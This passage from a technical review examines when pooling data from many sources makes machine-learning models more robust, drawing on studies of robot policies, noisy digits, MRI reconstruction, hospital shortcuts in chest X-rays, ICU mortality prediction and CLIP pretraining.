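| Random 10% of scenarios, such as a kitchen counter | Variety of scenes | 0.33 |
| The 10% of tasks most relevant to the test tasks | Variety of skills | 0.36 |
| Random 10% of the demonstrations of every task | Neither | 0.46 |

The score was 0.28 without pretraining and 0.58 after pretraining on the whole collection. Spreading the same amount of data over all scenarios instead of a tenth of them raised the score by 0.13, about as much as then increasing the data tenfold. The broad sample scored higher than the relevant-task sample even though a smaller share of its demonstrations covered the skills that the test tasks required (59.2% against 71.1%).

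Shi, Chen and colleagues also conclude that variety of scenes matters more than variety of skills under distribution shift. With visual distractions added, the broad sample beat the scene-poor sample by 0.13 and the skill-poor sample by 0.09. With new objects and environments, the margins were 0.13 and 0.08. The evidence for this ranking is weaker than the evidence for breadth in general, because it depends on a difference of 0.04 or 0.05 between the two narrow samples, one of which was hand-picked for relevance. But relevance alone probably doesn't explain the difference, because it should also have helped in familiar surroundings, where the margins were about equal.

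Pretraining on a variety of robots looked less necessary. Shi, Chen and colleagues compared two policies of the same design, one pretrained on AgiBot World, which uses one type of robot, and the other on Open X-Embodiment, which combines 2.4 million demonstrations from 22 types. They then trained both further on a simulated robot arm that appears in Open X-Embodiment but not in AgiBot World. The policy pretrained on many robots was slightly ahead with 125 demonstrations per task, but the two were level at 250, and the single-robot policy led beyond that. On a different, physical robot, the single-robot policy averaged 0.43 against 0.38 for the other, although it was much worse at folding shorts (0.48 against 0.65).

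This comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of robots, because the two collections also differ in size, tasks, camera positions and quality control. At one point the paper attributes the difference in results strictly to diversity, which the design cannot justify. The results do support its more cautious claim that good data from one robot can be enough for transfer to another.

Differences between human demonstrators hurt performance. One person may take twice as long as another to make the same movement. Because the policy predicts a fixed number of future steps, the same camera image then has different correct answers, just as hospitals A and B label doubtful radiographs differently. Shi, Chen and colleagues trained a small network to predict the typical speed for each image, then stretched or compressed the recorded movements to match it. This removed much of the variation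 in speed but kept the variety of routes. The average score rose from 0.46 to 0.53, the same as they got from 2.5 times as much pretraining data. Both policies learned from the same people's demonstrations, so the gain measures how much inconsistent speed hurt performance, and a large group of demonstrators who kept a similar pace might do no harm. The Tsinghua team likewise advises data collectors to standardize how they perform a task and how long they take.

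### Training on graded noise

Rooms and robots differ in so many ways that no one can say exactly how far a new one is from the training data. Li, Hong and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness May Be More Brittle Than We Think*, avoided this problem by creating the shift themselves. They added random noise to MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits, in ten steps. Level 0 images are clean, and each further level raises the standard deviation of the noise by 0.08 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. They also darkened the small colour photographs in the CIFAR-10 dataset and added the kind of grain cameras produce in poor light.

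For the digits, the total number of images was fixed, so two training levels had 30,000 images each and more levels meant fewer images per level. Li and colleagues first trained models on levels 0 and 1 only, using pooled training and more than twenty methods designed for domain generalisation. They then picked the models that did best at level 4 and tested them on slightly noisier images. The table shows accuracy for pooled training and for Mixup, which trains on blends of images from different domains.

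| Network and method | Level 4 | Level 5 | Level 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small network, pooled training | 77.8% | 47.7% | 26.5% |
| Small network, Mixup | 93.2% | 84.1% | 69.2% |
| Large network (ResNet-50), pooled training | 97.4% | 84.0% | 54.8% |
| Large network (ResNet-50), Mixup | 85.4% | 49.2% | 26.6% |

With pooled training, the small network lost 30 points after a single step of noise. Mixup was far better than pooled training in the small network but far worse in the large one, so a ranking of methods at one noise level, or with one network, may not hold for another. Li and colleagues traced some of the failures to the features the models used. The pooled model relied on small local details, which noise destroys, while the model trained with the method that did best at the highest noise level relied more on the digit's overall shape. Both sets of features work almost perfectly on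 clean images.

Adding noise level 2 and then further levels to the training data helped. The gap between the models that did best under mild noise and those that did best under strong noise also narrowed, but slowly, and it was still large with the widest training ranges. The special methods' lead over pooled training shrank as well, probably because they have less to contribute once the training data include the noise that the model will encounter.

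The total number of digit images stayed fixed, so extra images cannot explain the improvement. But each added noise level also extended the training range towards the noisier test images, so the improvement could come from the number of domains, their wider spread, or both.

In a second experiment, Li and colleagues varied only the spread between sources. They used pooled training on clean images plus images from one shifted level, and made that shift progressively larger. With noisy digits, training on a strong level also made models robust at every milder level. With rotated digits, adding strongly rotated images could make a model worse on slightly rotated ones than a model trained only on upright digits. With low-light photographs, adding moderately dark images helped at milder levels, but adding the darkest images lowered accuracy at those levels and even on clean photographs. Adding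 a very different source can therefore fail to make a model robust to the shifts between that source and the others.

Broad pretraining alone did not fill such gaps. Li and colleagues kept CLIP, a network that OpenAI trained on captioned web images, fixed and trained only a simple classifier on top of it with clean digits. On clean digits, it was as accurate as networks trained from scratch, but at the first level of noise one version of CLIP fell more than 40 points behind its counterpart trained from scratch. They suggest that such noise is rare in CLIP's training images. Adding mildly noisy digits to the classifier's training data sometimes greatly improved robustness.

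### One MRI dataset or thirteen

Medical sources are harder to control, but the largest comparison here uses them. Lin and Heckel (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Learning for Accelerated MRI*, trained networks to reconstruct magnetic resonance images from incomplete scans. Taking only a quarter of the usual measurements makes a scan faster but leaves many possible images that fit the data. The measurements from receiver coil $i$ are

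$$y_i = M F S_i x + z_i,$$

where $x$ is the image, $S_i$ describes how sensitive the coil is to each part of the body, $F$ is the Fourier transform, $M$ keeps a quarter of the measurements, and $z_i$ is noise. The network learns to recover $x$ from examples for which a full scan exists. Because the full scan supplies the right answer, hospitals have much less room to disagree about labels than they do about pneumonia, which makes this a favourable case for pooling.

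Lin and Heckel first checked whether pooling two domains hurts performance on either, which can happen in principle. Suppose a model removes noise by multiplying the image by a single factor, and the signal has energy 1. If the noise has energy 0.25 at one hospital and 1 at another, the best factors are $1/(1+0.25)=0.8$ and $1/(1+1)=0.5$. Pooling equal amounts of data gives a factor of about 0.62, which is too low for the first hospital and too high for the second. A more flexible model can avoid this compromise by estimating the noise in each image and choosing the factor to match.

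The networks seem to have had this flexibility. A network trained on both knees and brains did as well on each as a network trained on that body part alone, and the same was true for pairs of image contrasts and pairs of magnetic field strengths. This held when Lin and Heckel halved the pooled training set, so the result did not depend on the pooled network having more images. Performance was also comparable when one domain had ten times as much data as the other.

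One MRI study tested robustness by training models on several pooled domains and testing them on a kind of image that none of those domains contained. It trained on knees and tested on brains, trained on three brain contrasts and tested on a fourth, and trained on scans from weaker magnets and tested on scans from stronger ones. It compared each pooled model with a model trained on whichever single domain worked best on the test domain. This comparison favours the single domain, because choosing it required test data. Pooling still gave higher effective robustness in all three cases.

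Each domain supplied 2,048 images, so a pool of six had six times as much data as the single domain. Measuring effective robustness partly corrects for this. Lin and Heckel also trained on a quarter of the data, and single-domain models of different sizes lay close to one trend line. More images of the same kind should therefore move a model along that line, but the pooled models lay above it. This is decent evidence that variety helps, though a pool cut down to 2,048 images would have been a better test.

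A smaller experiment comes closer to such a test. The experiment simulated scans 2, 4, 8 or 16 times faster than normal, from a single collection of knee scans, and tested models on scans 3 times faster. It measured similarity to the full image with SSIM, where 1 is a perfect match. The best model trained on a single speed scored 0.906, the model trained on all four 0.912, and a model trained at the test speed 0.921. Variety in speed alone therefore closed 40% of the gap between the best single-speed model and the one trained at the test speed, though that gap was small.

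#### The four out-of-distribution tests

In the main comparison, Lin and Heckel trained networks on 13 datasets with 413,000 image slices and compared them with networks trained on either the knee part (about 42,000 slices) or the brain part (about 100,000) of fastMRI, the standard collection in this field. The amount of training data therefore varied greatly along with the number of sources. The table shows results for their strongest type of network on four datasets left out of training. It reports LPIPS, a distance between the reconstruction and the full image that agrees fairly well with radiologists' judgements, so lower is better.

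| Test dataset | fastMRI knee | fastMRI brain | 13 datasets | Trained on the test domain | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-359, side-view brain slices | 0.306 | 0.251 | 0.173 | 0.161 | 87% |
| Stanford 2D, various body parts | 0.244 | 0.241 | 0.228 | 0.226 | 87% |
| NYU, knees | 0.201 | 0.223 | 0.198 | 0.193 | 38% |
| M4Raw GRE, brains in a weak magnet | 0.344 | 0.273 | 0.269 | 0.219 | 7% |

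The last column shows how much of the gap between the better fastMRI model and the model trained on the test domain was closed. This share is imprecise where the scores differ by only a few thousandths, as for NYU. On fastMRI knees and brains, the network trained on 13 datasets matched the specialised networks to within 0.001.

The test sets are also closer to the training data than they seem. The 13 training datasets include CC-359 brain scans sliced in two other directions, so the largest improvement was on a new view of a source already used in training. They also include M4Raw brain images with other contrasts, from the same make of weak scanner, but the improvement on M4Raw GRE was tiny. On a related measure, DISTS, the network trained on 13 datasets was even slightly worse there than the fastMRI brain network (0.179 against 0.174). The results therefore support pooling for new views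 and scan settings more clearly than for new hospitals.

Lin and Heckel think the pool helps because it contains images closer to the test images. They used CLIP's internal features to find the training image most similar to each test image, then averaged the similarities. Training sets with a higher average gave better reconstructions. This agrees with the argument that a source helps by filling gaps, but it is a correlation, and the training sets also differ in size, so it cannot establish the cause.

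Sometimes the added data made no difference. Networks trained on 4,500 brain images without visible disease reconstructed diseased areas as accurately as networks also trained on 2,500 images with disease. In Lin and Heckel's explanation, reconstruction depends on small local patterns, and the patterns in diseased tissue also occur elsewhere in healthy images.

#### Losing robustness after training

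A hospital that receives a network trained on 13 datasets may want to fine-tune it, which means training it further on the hospital's own images. Lin and Heckel tried this with each of the four test datasets in turn. Each time, the network improved on the dataset used for fine-tuning but became worse on all the others. A hospital that uses one scanner for one purpose might accept this, but it would lose some protection if it later changed scanners.

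Training for too long can have a similar effect. A network trained on one kind of brain image got better at reconstructing knees for about 15 passes through the data and then got worse, while its reconstructions of brains kept improving slightly up to pass 60. Lin and Heckel therefore stopped training the large models once progress on fastMRI knees became marginal. Comparisons between sets of sources also need to control for training time, because a model trained for longer may look less robust for reasons unrelated to its data.

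### Which comparisons isolate diversity?

Sources can conflict more in medical classification than in reconstruction. In *Training Set Diversity*, Mes, Wijkhuizen and colleagues (2026) trained three types of network to classify breast lesions in 8,403 ultrasound images from ten public datasets and seven countries. They trained on one dataset, on all but one, and on a limited amount of data from all ten. The last setup separates the effect of variety from that of quantity, but it leaves no unseen dataset to test on. Performance depended strongly on which datasets were in the training set, and some consistently produced better models than others. These results and Compton and colleagues' size-matched X-ray experiments both suggest that the number of datasets is a poor guide to how well a model will do.

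The clearest evidence that variety helps at a fixed data size comes from the experiments with robot environments, robot pretraining samples and noisy digits. The comparison of one MRI dataset with thirteen can't separate the effect of variety from that of data quantity, and the comparison of robot types can't separate it from the effects of almost everything else that changed.

| What varied | What stayed fixed | Total data fixed? | Result |
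|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 32 environments (*Data Scaling Laws*) | Task, object, robot | Yes, in part of the grid | Higher scores in new environments |
| A tenth of scenarios or all of them (Shi, Chen and colleagues) | Robot, later training | Yes | 0.33 to 0.46 |
| Relevant tasks only or all tasks (Shi, Chen and colleagues) | Robot, later training | Yes | 0.36 to 0.46 |
| 22 robot types or one (Shi, Chen and colleagues) | Policy design, later training | No | 0.38 with 22 types, 0.43 with one |
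| Number of noise levels (Li and colleagues) | Original digits | Yes | Better under stronger noise, with large gaps remaining |
| One scan speed or four (Lin and Heckel) | Collection of knee scans | Same scans | SSIM 0.906 to 0.912 |
| One MRI dataset or 13 (Lin and Heckel) | Network design | No | LPIPS lower by 0.003 to 0.078 |
| One, nine or ten ultrasound datasets (Mes and colleagues) | Three network designs | Only in the limited-data set | Strong dependence on which datasets |

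## When does adding a source make a model worse?

Lin and Heckel's MRI networks did not get worse when their training data combined knee and brain scans. But adding a second hospital's data can make a diagnostic model worse, even if both hospitals label every image correctly, because the model can learn to use the hospital as a clue to the diagnosis.

### How the hospital becomes a shortcut

In the data that Compton and colleagues prepared, 26.01% of the radiographs in CheXpert, the Stanford dataset, show edema (fluid in the lungs), against 1.23% in PadChest. Knowing only which dataset an image came from therefore changes the odds of edema by a factor of

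$$\frac{0.2601/0.7399}{0.0123/0.9877}\approx\frac{0.352}{0.0125}\approx 28.$$

A model trained on both datasets can exploit the difference in edema rates between the hospitals, because radiographs reveal which hospital they came from. CheXpert has about 192,000 images and PadChest about 100,000. Edema appears in 17.5% of the pooled images, and 98% of the images with edema come from CheXpert. A model that ignores the lungs, recognises the hospital and outputs that hospital's edema rate has an average training loss (cross-entropy, the usual choice for classifiers) 14% lower than that of a model that outputs 17.5% for everyone.

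A better model combines the hospital an image came from with the signs in the lungs. Suppose a slightly hazy lung is three times as common in patients with edema as in patients without it, at both hospitals. Multiplying the odds by three gives a 51% probability of edema for a CheXpert image and 3.6% for an equally hazy PadChest image. For the probability to exceed 50%, the signs in the lungs must be more than 2.8 times as common in patients with edema as in those without it at CheXpert, and more than 80 times as common at PadChest. The model will therefore miss many PadChest patients with edema and raise false alarms about CheXpert patients without it.

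This inference is sound as long as the model serves only these two hospitals and their edema rates stay the same. It can improve average results. Zech and colleagues' model trained on both NIH and Mount Sinai images did better on a joint test set from the two hospitals than models trained on either alone. But it can make the model less accurate for particular groups of patients, and at any third hospital whose images resemble CheXpert's but whose patients rarely have edema.

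Which hospital comes first also matters. For a model trained only on CheXpert, the threshold is about 2.8 for every image. Adding PadChest raises the threshold for PadChest images to 80, so the model may miss more PadChest patients with edema than it did before. A model trained only on PadChest already has a threshold of 80, and adding CheXpert gives it about 50,000 more cases of edema. By this reasoning, the most harmful additions are hospitals where the disease is rarer than in the original data.

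### The evidence from four X-ray datasets

Compton and colleagues ran their experiments on CheXpert, PadChest, the NIH dataset and MIMIC-CXR, another large public collection. They trained each network to predict one of nine yes-or-no labels (seven diseases, "any of these" and "no finding"). For each label and each ordered pair of datasets, they compared a model trained on the first dataset with a model trained on both, which gives 108 settings. They trained three copies of every model and measured worst-group accuracy, where the groups were the sick and healthy patients at each of the two hospitals.

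This test favours adding data, because the added images come from the hospital that the single-hospital model was not trained on. Even so, worst-group accuracy fell in 43% of settings. It fell in 51% when the two-hospital training sets were cut to the size of the original one, so some of the benefit in the other settings came from having more images. Adding the NIH dataset lowered worst-group accuracy most often (59% of the time), followed by PadChest (44%), CheXpert (37%) and MIMIC-CXR (33%). For most diseases, the rarer the disease was in the added dataset compared with the original, the worse the results, as expected from the threshold argument.

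To check whether the models were using the hospital to predict edema, they divided the patients into two groups. The shortcut group contained CheXpert patients with edema and PadChest patients without it, for whom the rule "CheXpert means edema, PadChest means no edema" is right. The leftover group contained everyone else. Learning more about lungs should not make a model worse on either group, whereas using the hospital should raise accuracy in the shortcut group and lower it in the leftover group. Both changes occurred in 37 of the 47 settings where worst-group accuracy fell.

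The patients the model classified least accurately also belonged to the leftover group in 44 of those 47 settings. This is weaker evidence, because the same was true in 48 of the 61 settings where the second hospital helped, and sick patients at a hospital that has few of them are hard to classify anyway.

Compton and colleagues fitted a simple linear classifier to the internal features of networks trained to detect disease. The classifier distinguished the hospitals almost perfectly, including hospitals absent from the network's training data, though the same features predicted disease with only 70–80% accuracy. In another test, a network given only the central 8 × 8 pixels of each image, about 0.1% of its area, identified which of four datasets the image came from 73% of the time. Cropping out the text markers in the corners would therefore not remove the clue to an image's source.

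Adding data from a second hospital almost always helped with cardiomegaly (an enlarged heart) but rarely with pneumonia, although the prevalence of both differs widely between datasets. Cardiomegaly is easier to detect, so perhaps using the hospital as a clue improves a network's predictions less. Median worst-group accuracy was 0.36 for cardiomegaly and 0.16 for pneumonia. These low figures suggest that the cut-off is part of the problem. A model that predicts disease only when the estimated probability is above 50% will miss most patients with a rare disease, even if it scores them higher than patients without it. A separate cut-off for each hospital might recover some of the lost accuracy, but a team could not set one for a new hospital without knowing something about its disease rate.

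### Why balancing the labels can fail

An obvious remedy is to make the disease equally common at every hospital in the training set. Compton and colleagues did this by discarding images without the disease from the hospital where it was rarer. This can remove much of the data. PadChest has about 1,230 images with edema, and raising their share to 26.01% means keeping only about 3,500 of the 98,800 images without it, which discards about 95% of the dataset.

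In the 47 settings where adding a second hospital had made results worse, balancing improved on the unbalanced pool in 45, but it beat training on the single hospital in only 33. In the 61 settings where a second hospital had helped, balancing made results worse in 26, probably because of the lost images. Across all 108 settings, training on the balanced pool did worse than training on the single hospital in about 19%, compared with 43% for the unbalanced pool. Balancing did worse than not balancing in 27% of settings, or 16% when the training set size was held fixed.

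Lost images cannot explain the 16%, since those comparisons used training sets of equal size. Compton and colleagues point to theoretical work by Puli and colleagues (2022), which shows that balancing can remove the overall link between hospital and disease but leave a link among images that look alike. For example, suppose edema makes an image one step brighter, and hospital A's scanner also makes images one step brighter than hospital B's. Half the patients at each hospital have edema, so hospital and disease are unrelated overall. But an image of medium brightness could come from either a healthy patient at A or a sick patient at B. Among those images, knowing the hospital is enough to make the diagnosis, so the model can improve its predictions by using even a marker that identifies the hospital correctly only 80% of the time. At a third hospital with B's scanner and A's marker, the model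 would call patients with edema healthy.

This problem arises only if the model can't be sure which hospital an image came from. Otherwise it could correct for the brightness of that hospital's scanner. Balancing failed most often for atelectasis (a partly collapsed lung), and the atelectasis networks' features were the least informative about the hospital, identifying it 93% of the time against 99% for the others. This fits the theory, but one disease is weak evidence for it.

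Other reasons lie in how classifiers fit data. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020), in *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, asked why pooled training uses a misleading feature even when the true features predict every label correctly. Their standard example is telling cows from camels when most cows stand on grass and most camels on sand, so the background agrees with the label in all but a minority of examples.

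They first analysed the max-margin classifier, a linear classifier that uses the smallest weights that keep every example at a distance of at least 1 from the boundary, on a suitable scale. Larger datasets generally need larger weights, perhaps because they contain more hard cases. It is therefore cheaper to let the background handle the majority and fit the true features only to the minority. Let $\|w_{\min}\|$ and $\|w_{\text{all}}\|$ be the sizes of the weights needed to fit the minority and the whole dataset with the true features alone. The weight on a background feature with values of −1 and 1 is then at least

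$$1-2\sqrt{\|w_{\min}\|/\|w_{\text{all}}\|}.$$

If the ratio is 0.04, the background gets a weight of at least 0.6. Reversing the background then moves an example by 1.2, enough to carry it across the boundary from a distance of 1. Copying minority examples until the two groups are equal in size does not help, because the set of distinct points stays the same. Discarding majority examples helps, but it leaves less data for training.

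The length of training matters too. Gradient descent, the step-by-step procedure that trains most networks, starts by giving weight to every feature that correlates with the label. If the background agrees with the label in 90% of examples, the first step changes the background's weight in proportion to 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. Later steps undo this very slowly: in Nagarajan and colleagues' analysis, the background's relative influence after $t$ steps shrinks like $1/\ln t$, so the influence left after a thousand steps halves only by step one million. Copying minority examples would help here because it removes the correlation that gives the background its initial weight.

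A model can fail on a minority source even when colour and label are unrelated. In one experiment, most of the training photographs of cats and dogs had a bluish tint and the rest a greenish one, regardless of the animal. When every test image was greenish, a network's accuracy fell by about 20 points or more. Equalising the labels across sources therefore does not guarantee that a model will work equally well on all of them.

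### Choosing which hospitals to add

A team that pays for data would like to know in advance which additions will help. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, studied this with eICU, a database of intensive-care records from 208 American hospitals. They chose the 12 hospitals with the most suitable records and used 1,500 patient stays from each for training and 400 for testing. To predict death, they trained logistic regression (a simple linear method), boosted decision trees and an LSTM (a neural network for sequences of measurements).

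For each hospital, they doubled the training set by adding data from one other hospital and measured the change in AUC on the original hospital's patients. With logistic regression, adding hospital 443 raised the AUC at hospital 243 by 0.08 and lowered it at hospital 420 by 0.01. A loss that small could be chance, because mortality was 5–10% at most hospitals and 400 test patients would therefore include only 20 to 40 deaths. Averaging over repeated runs reduces this noise somewhat. The changes were not all noise, though, since hospitals whose data alone trained a good model for a target hospital also tended to help when added to that hospital's own data, with a correlation of 0.47.

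Shen and colleagues explain the losses in terms of divergence, a measure $\delta$ of how far one distribution is from another. They consider a family of such measures, the f-divergences, for which a pool is never further from the test distribution $T$ than its sources are on average. Let $c$ be the difference between that average and the pool's own divergence. Adding a source $S_k$, which then makes up $n_k$ of the pool's $n$ examples, cannot bring the pool closer to $T$ if

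$$\delta(S_k,T)\;\ge\;\delta(\text{new pool},T)+\frac{c\,n}{n_k}.$$

Suppose 50% of the target hospital's patients are elderly, but only 20% of patients in the training data are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, an f-divergence, of the training data from the target is 0.193. The table shows the effect of adding an equal number of patients from another hospital.

| Share of elderly patients at the added hospital | Its divergence from the target | Right-hand side of the condition | Divergence of the new pool |
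|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.193 | 0.385 (condition not met) | 0 |
| 10% | 0.368 | 0.290 (condition met) | 0.270 |

Adding the hospital with 80% elderly patients makes the pool match the target exactly, even though that hospital is as far from the target as the original data. A source's own distance from the target is therefore an incomplete guide to its value. The condition is also awkward to use, because checking it requires the new pool's divergence, which a team could compare directly with the old pool's. Moreover, a higher divergence raises only an upper bound on the error, and the bound and the error can move in opposite directions, as with hospitals A and B earlier.

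Shen and colleagues propose a simpler score for practical use. They train a classifier to distinguish the candidate hospital's records from the target's, then average its estimated probability of "candidate" over the candidate's records. The score is near 0.5 if the two hospitals' records are similar and near 1 if they differ greatly. Training on the candidate's data instead of the target's changes the AUC, and the score's correlation with that change was −0.30, so it accounts for only about 9% of the variation. Differences in mortality or in the patients' age, sex and race had no significant correlation with the change. The score needs few records, though, since scores from 50 records were very similar to scores from 2,000.

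The score is weak, but it was useful for choosing which hospitals to add at the two hospitals where it was tested. With logistic regression, the AUC at hospital 199 was 0.842 with its own data, 0.855 after adding the three closest hospitals and 0.826 after adding the three furthest. Adding a mixture of hospitals of the same total size left it at 0.842. At hospital 443, adding the three closest hospitals also worked best, although the LSTM improved slightly even with the three furthest. Worst-group accuracy, measured across racial groups, was less predictable. Adding the three closest hospitals raised it from 0.583 to 0.833 at hospital 443 but lowered it from 0.750 to 0.500 at hospital 199, probably because some groups were very small.

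The score rates each candidate alone, so it would miss the value of the hospital with 80% elderly patients. It is also unlikely to detect a different labelling rule. Including the patients' outcomes in the classifier changed the score's correlation with performance only from −0.301 to −0.300.

Whether adding a source does harm also depends on where the model will be used. Shen and colleagues trained models to predict income from US census records, first with 4,000 people from South Dakota and then with 12,000 Californians added. The addition made four of the five kinds of model 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points less accurate on South Dakotans. On a test set that mixed the sources, however, the accuracy of logistic regression rose from 76.8% to 78.4%. Distance was a poor guide to which states' data would help in South Dakota, since data from Louisiana were as useful as a mixture from nearby states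 such as Nebraska and Iowa. Mixing sources of captioned web images can also dilute a good source.

### Sources that break the misleading pattern

Choosing the most similar sources can be a mistake if they all share the same misleading feature. The clearest demonstration uses Colored MNIST, the tinted handwritten digits in Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz's benchmark. In *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI); From Domain-Invariant to Domain-General Representations*, Salaudeen and Koyejo (2022) trained models to tell the digits 0–4 from 5–9. A quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, so a model that uses only shape can reach at most 75% accuracy. Colour agrees with the label for 90% of images in one domain, 80% in another and 10% in a third.

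The model trains on two sources in which colour is a good guide and is tested on the third domain, in which colour is nearly always wrong. Salaudeen and Koyejo repeated the test with an extra training source. The table also gives results for GroupDRO, which concentrates on the training source with the highest loss. The second column is based on the assumption that the sources are equally large.

| Agreement between colour and label in each training source | Average agreement | Test accuracy, pooled training | Test accuracy, GroupDRO |
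|---|---|---|---|
| 90%, 80% | 85% | 26.5% | 26.0% |
| 90%, 80%, 70% | 80% | 16.3% | 36.4% |
| 90%, 80%, 20% | 63% | 52.6% | 71.4% |

Both additions increase the number of sources from two to three, so the number cannot explain why their results differ. With the 70% source added, colour still predicts the label better than shape does (80% against 75%), and pooled training did even worse than with two sources. With the 20% source added instead, shape predicts the label better than colour does. Adding Hospital C had the same effect in the earlier example of breathing tubes.

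Pooled training still fell far short of 75%. GroupDRO came close to 75% with the same three sources, so the data contained enough information, but pooled training failed to use it. Methods for finding invariant features, such as invariant risk minimisation, are meant to close the same gap.

These figures are optimistic, because Salaudeen and Koyejo used labelled images from the test domain to choose among trained models. When they chose without such images, pooled training on the original two sources scored 10.0%. The 20% source also resembles the test domain, so some of its benefit may come from that similarity. But when they held out the 90% domain instead, adding the 20% source lowered pooled training's accuracy from 61.9% to 58.4%.

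### Matching sources to a common centre

Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Pooling*, propose filtering out unsuitable sources automatically with a method they call matching. Each source $k$ has an average feature vector $\mu_k$. Matching starts from a central point $c$, keeps the sources whose averages lie within a distance $\tau$ of it, moves $c$ to the average of the kept data, and repeats the last two steps until $c$ settles. This prevents a single unusual hospital from shifting the pool far towards itself.

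Their theory assumes that the sources' averages scatter around the target's average, $\mu_*$, and that every source has the same internal variance, $\sigma^2$. A simple pool of infinitely many sources has the right centre but too much spread, with covariance $\sigma^2 I+\Sigma_\mu$, where $\Sigma_\mu$ is the variation between sources. Roy and colleagues state that matching removes $\Sigma_\mu$ completely if $c$ converges to $\mu_*$. This seems too strong for a fixed $\tau$, because the sources that matching keeps still differ from one another. For example, in one dimension, if their averages are spread evenly within $\tau$ of the centre, those averages still have a variance of $\tau^2/3$.

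The assumption that the target lies at the centre is a bigger problem. If the target is a children's hospital and most sources are adult hospitals, matching would keep the typical adult hospitals and could discard the only source that resembles the target.

Roy and colleagues tested a version that selects individual images rather than whole sources. Models had to detect abnormalities in a dataset absent from training, and the six datasets covered brain MRI, liver CT, chest X-rays, retinal scans and tissue slides. Their method had the highest AUC in six of nine comparisons, but four of those six leads were smaller than 0.3 points. The largest was 4.1 points, on chest X-rays. On tissue slides, their method was 4.9 points behind the best competitor. Its performance never fell as they added training datasets one at a time, while each competitor in that comparison got worse on at least one dataset.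 But their method also reweights the image features and adds terms to the training loss, so these results don't isolate the effect of matching.

Matching would also have trouble with the coloured digits. Each colour is about equally common in every domain, so the average image is nearly the same in the 20% source, which improves the model, and the 70% source, which does not. Comparing averages within each class would distinguish the two, but the 20% source would then lie far from the 90% and 80% sources, and matching could reject the only helpful addition.

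## How does the mix of pretraining sources affect robustness?

Companies that pretrain general-purpose models have far more data sources to choose from than a group of hospitals, which has a few dozen at most. Pretraining means training a model on a very large collection of data before adapting it to a particular task. The data often come from millions of websites, too many to inspect one by one, so developers have to decide which kinds of web data to include and in what proportions. Much of the research on this question began with OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021.

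### How CLIP learns from captions

Ordinary image classifiers learn from photographs that people have sorted into fixed categories, such as the 1,000 in ImageNet. CLIP learned from 400 million web images and the text that came with them. One of its two networks turns an image into a vector (a list of numbers), and the other does the same for a caption. Training makes each image's vector point in nearly the same direction as its caption's vector.

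In each step, the networks process a batch of $B$ pairs. Let $s_{ij}$ be the cosine of the angle between the vectors of image $i$ and caption $j$, which is 1 if they point the same way. The loss for image $i$ is

$$-\log\frac{\exp(s_{ii}/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)},$$

where $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much small differences count. The fraction is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. With $\tau=0.1$ and three captions whose cosines are 0.3 (the right one), 0.2 and 0.1, it is about 67%. A matching term asks the model to pick the right image for each caption. Losses of this kind, which compare matching pairs with mismatched ones, are called contrastive.

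A user can then classify images without any further training, which is called zero-shot classification. They write a caption for each category, such as "a photo of a dog", and CLIP outputs the category whose caption is closest to the image.

CLIP was unusually robust to variants of the ImageNet test set. ImageNet-V2 repeats the original collection procedure with new photographs, ImageNet-Sketch contains black-and-white sketches, ImageNet-R contains art and other renditions, and ObjectNet shows objects against unusual backgrounds and from unusual angles. Most models trained on ImageNet lose about 12 percentage points of accuracy on ImageNet-V2. CLIP lost about 6, and it also did better on the other variants. Years of work on special training methods had not achieved this. But OpenAI had used far more images, taken them from different sources, replaced labels with captions and changed the loss,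 so the result alone could not show which change mattered.

### Separating the images from the captions

Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, examined five possible causes.

| Possible cause | Comparison | Effect on effective robustness |
|---|---|---|
| Number of images | Random subsets of one dataset (in earlier studies) | None, although accuracy changes |
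| Captions during training | Captions or labels for the same images | Almost none |
| Wording of the captions at test time | Over 100 combinations of wordings and category names | No more than from mixing in random guesses |
| Contrastive loss | Several contrastive methods trained on ImageNet | Little or none |
| Choice of images | Flickr images instead of ImageNet | Large |

Testing how captions affect robustness requires images with both captions and labels. Much of ImageNet came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, and researchers recovered the original titles, descriptions and tags of 463,622 images. A CLIP model trained on this text and an ordinary classifier trained on the labels had roughly the same effective robustness, far below that of OpenAI's CLIP. Starting the CLIP training from OpenAI's text network raised accuracy but not effective robustness.

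In another experiment, Fang and colleagues removed most of the language from YFCC-15M, a dataset of about 15 million Flickr images with text on which CLIP was known to become more robust. They started with a network that had learned from the images alone, by matching altered copies of the same image. They then trained it as an ordinary classifier on the 1.7 million images whose text mentioned exactly one ImageNet category. It reached 35.7% accuracy on ImageNet and an average of 18.8% on the shifted test sets, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for CLIP, which used all the text. By this account, captions matter mainly because they let developers use unlabelled images.

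Fang and colleagues conclude that a more diverse training distribution is the main cause of CLIP's robustness. Their experiments are good evidence that the distribution matters, but weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because Flickr images differ from ImageNet images in many ways and no experiment varied diversity alone. *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget* (2023) also points out that the models in these experiments had low accuracy, and treats the cause of CLIP's robustness as an open question. Using ImageNet as the only ordinary test set also overstates the robustness of models trained on other data. Shi, Carlini and Balashankar designed their measure of effective robustness to correct this.

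### Mixing six web sources

If the choice of images matters most, training on several collections might combine their strengths. *Quality Not Quantity* (Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) tested this with six sources of captioned images: Flickr (YFCC), the stock-photo site Shutterstock, Reddit (RedCaps), Wikipedia (WIT), and two collections from the wider web, LAION and Conceptual Captions. Each source supplied between 5 and 15.5 million image-caption pairs.

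In the first experiments, each CLIP model was trained on a single source, and no source was best on every test set. Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, while Reddit gave the highest effective robustness on ObjectNet. On ImageNet-V2, all six sources produced the same trend line. Wikipedia, though carefully curated, did not consistently beat sources with little filtering.

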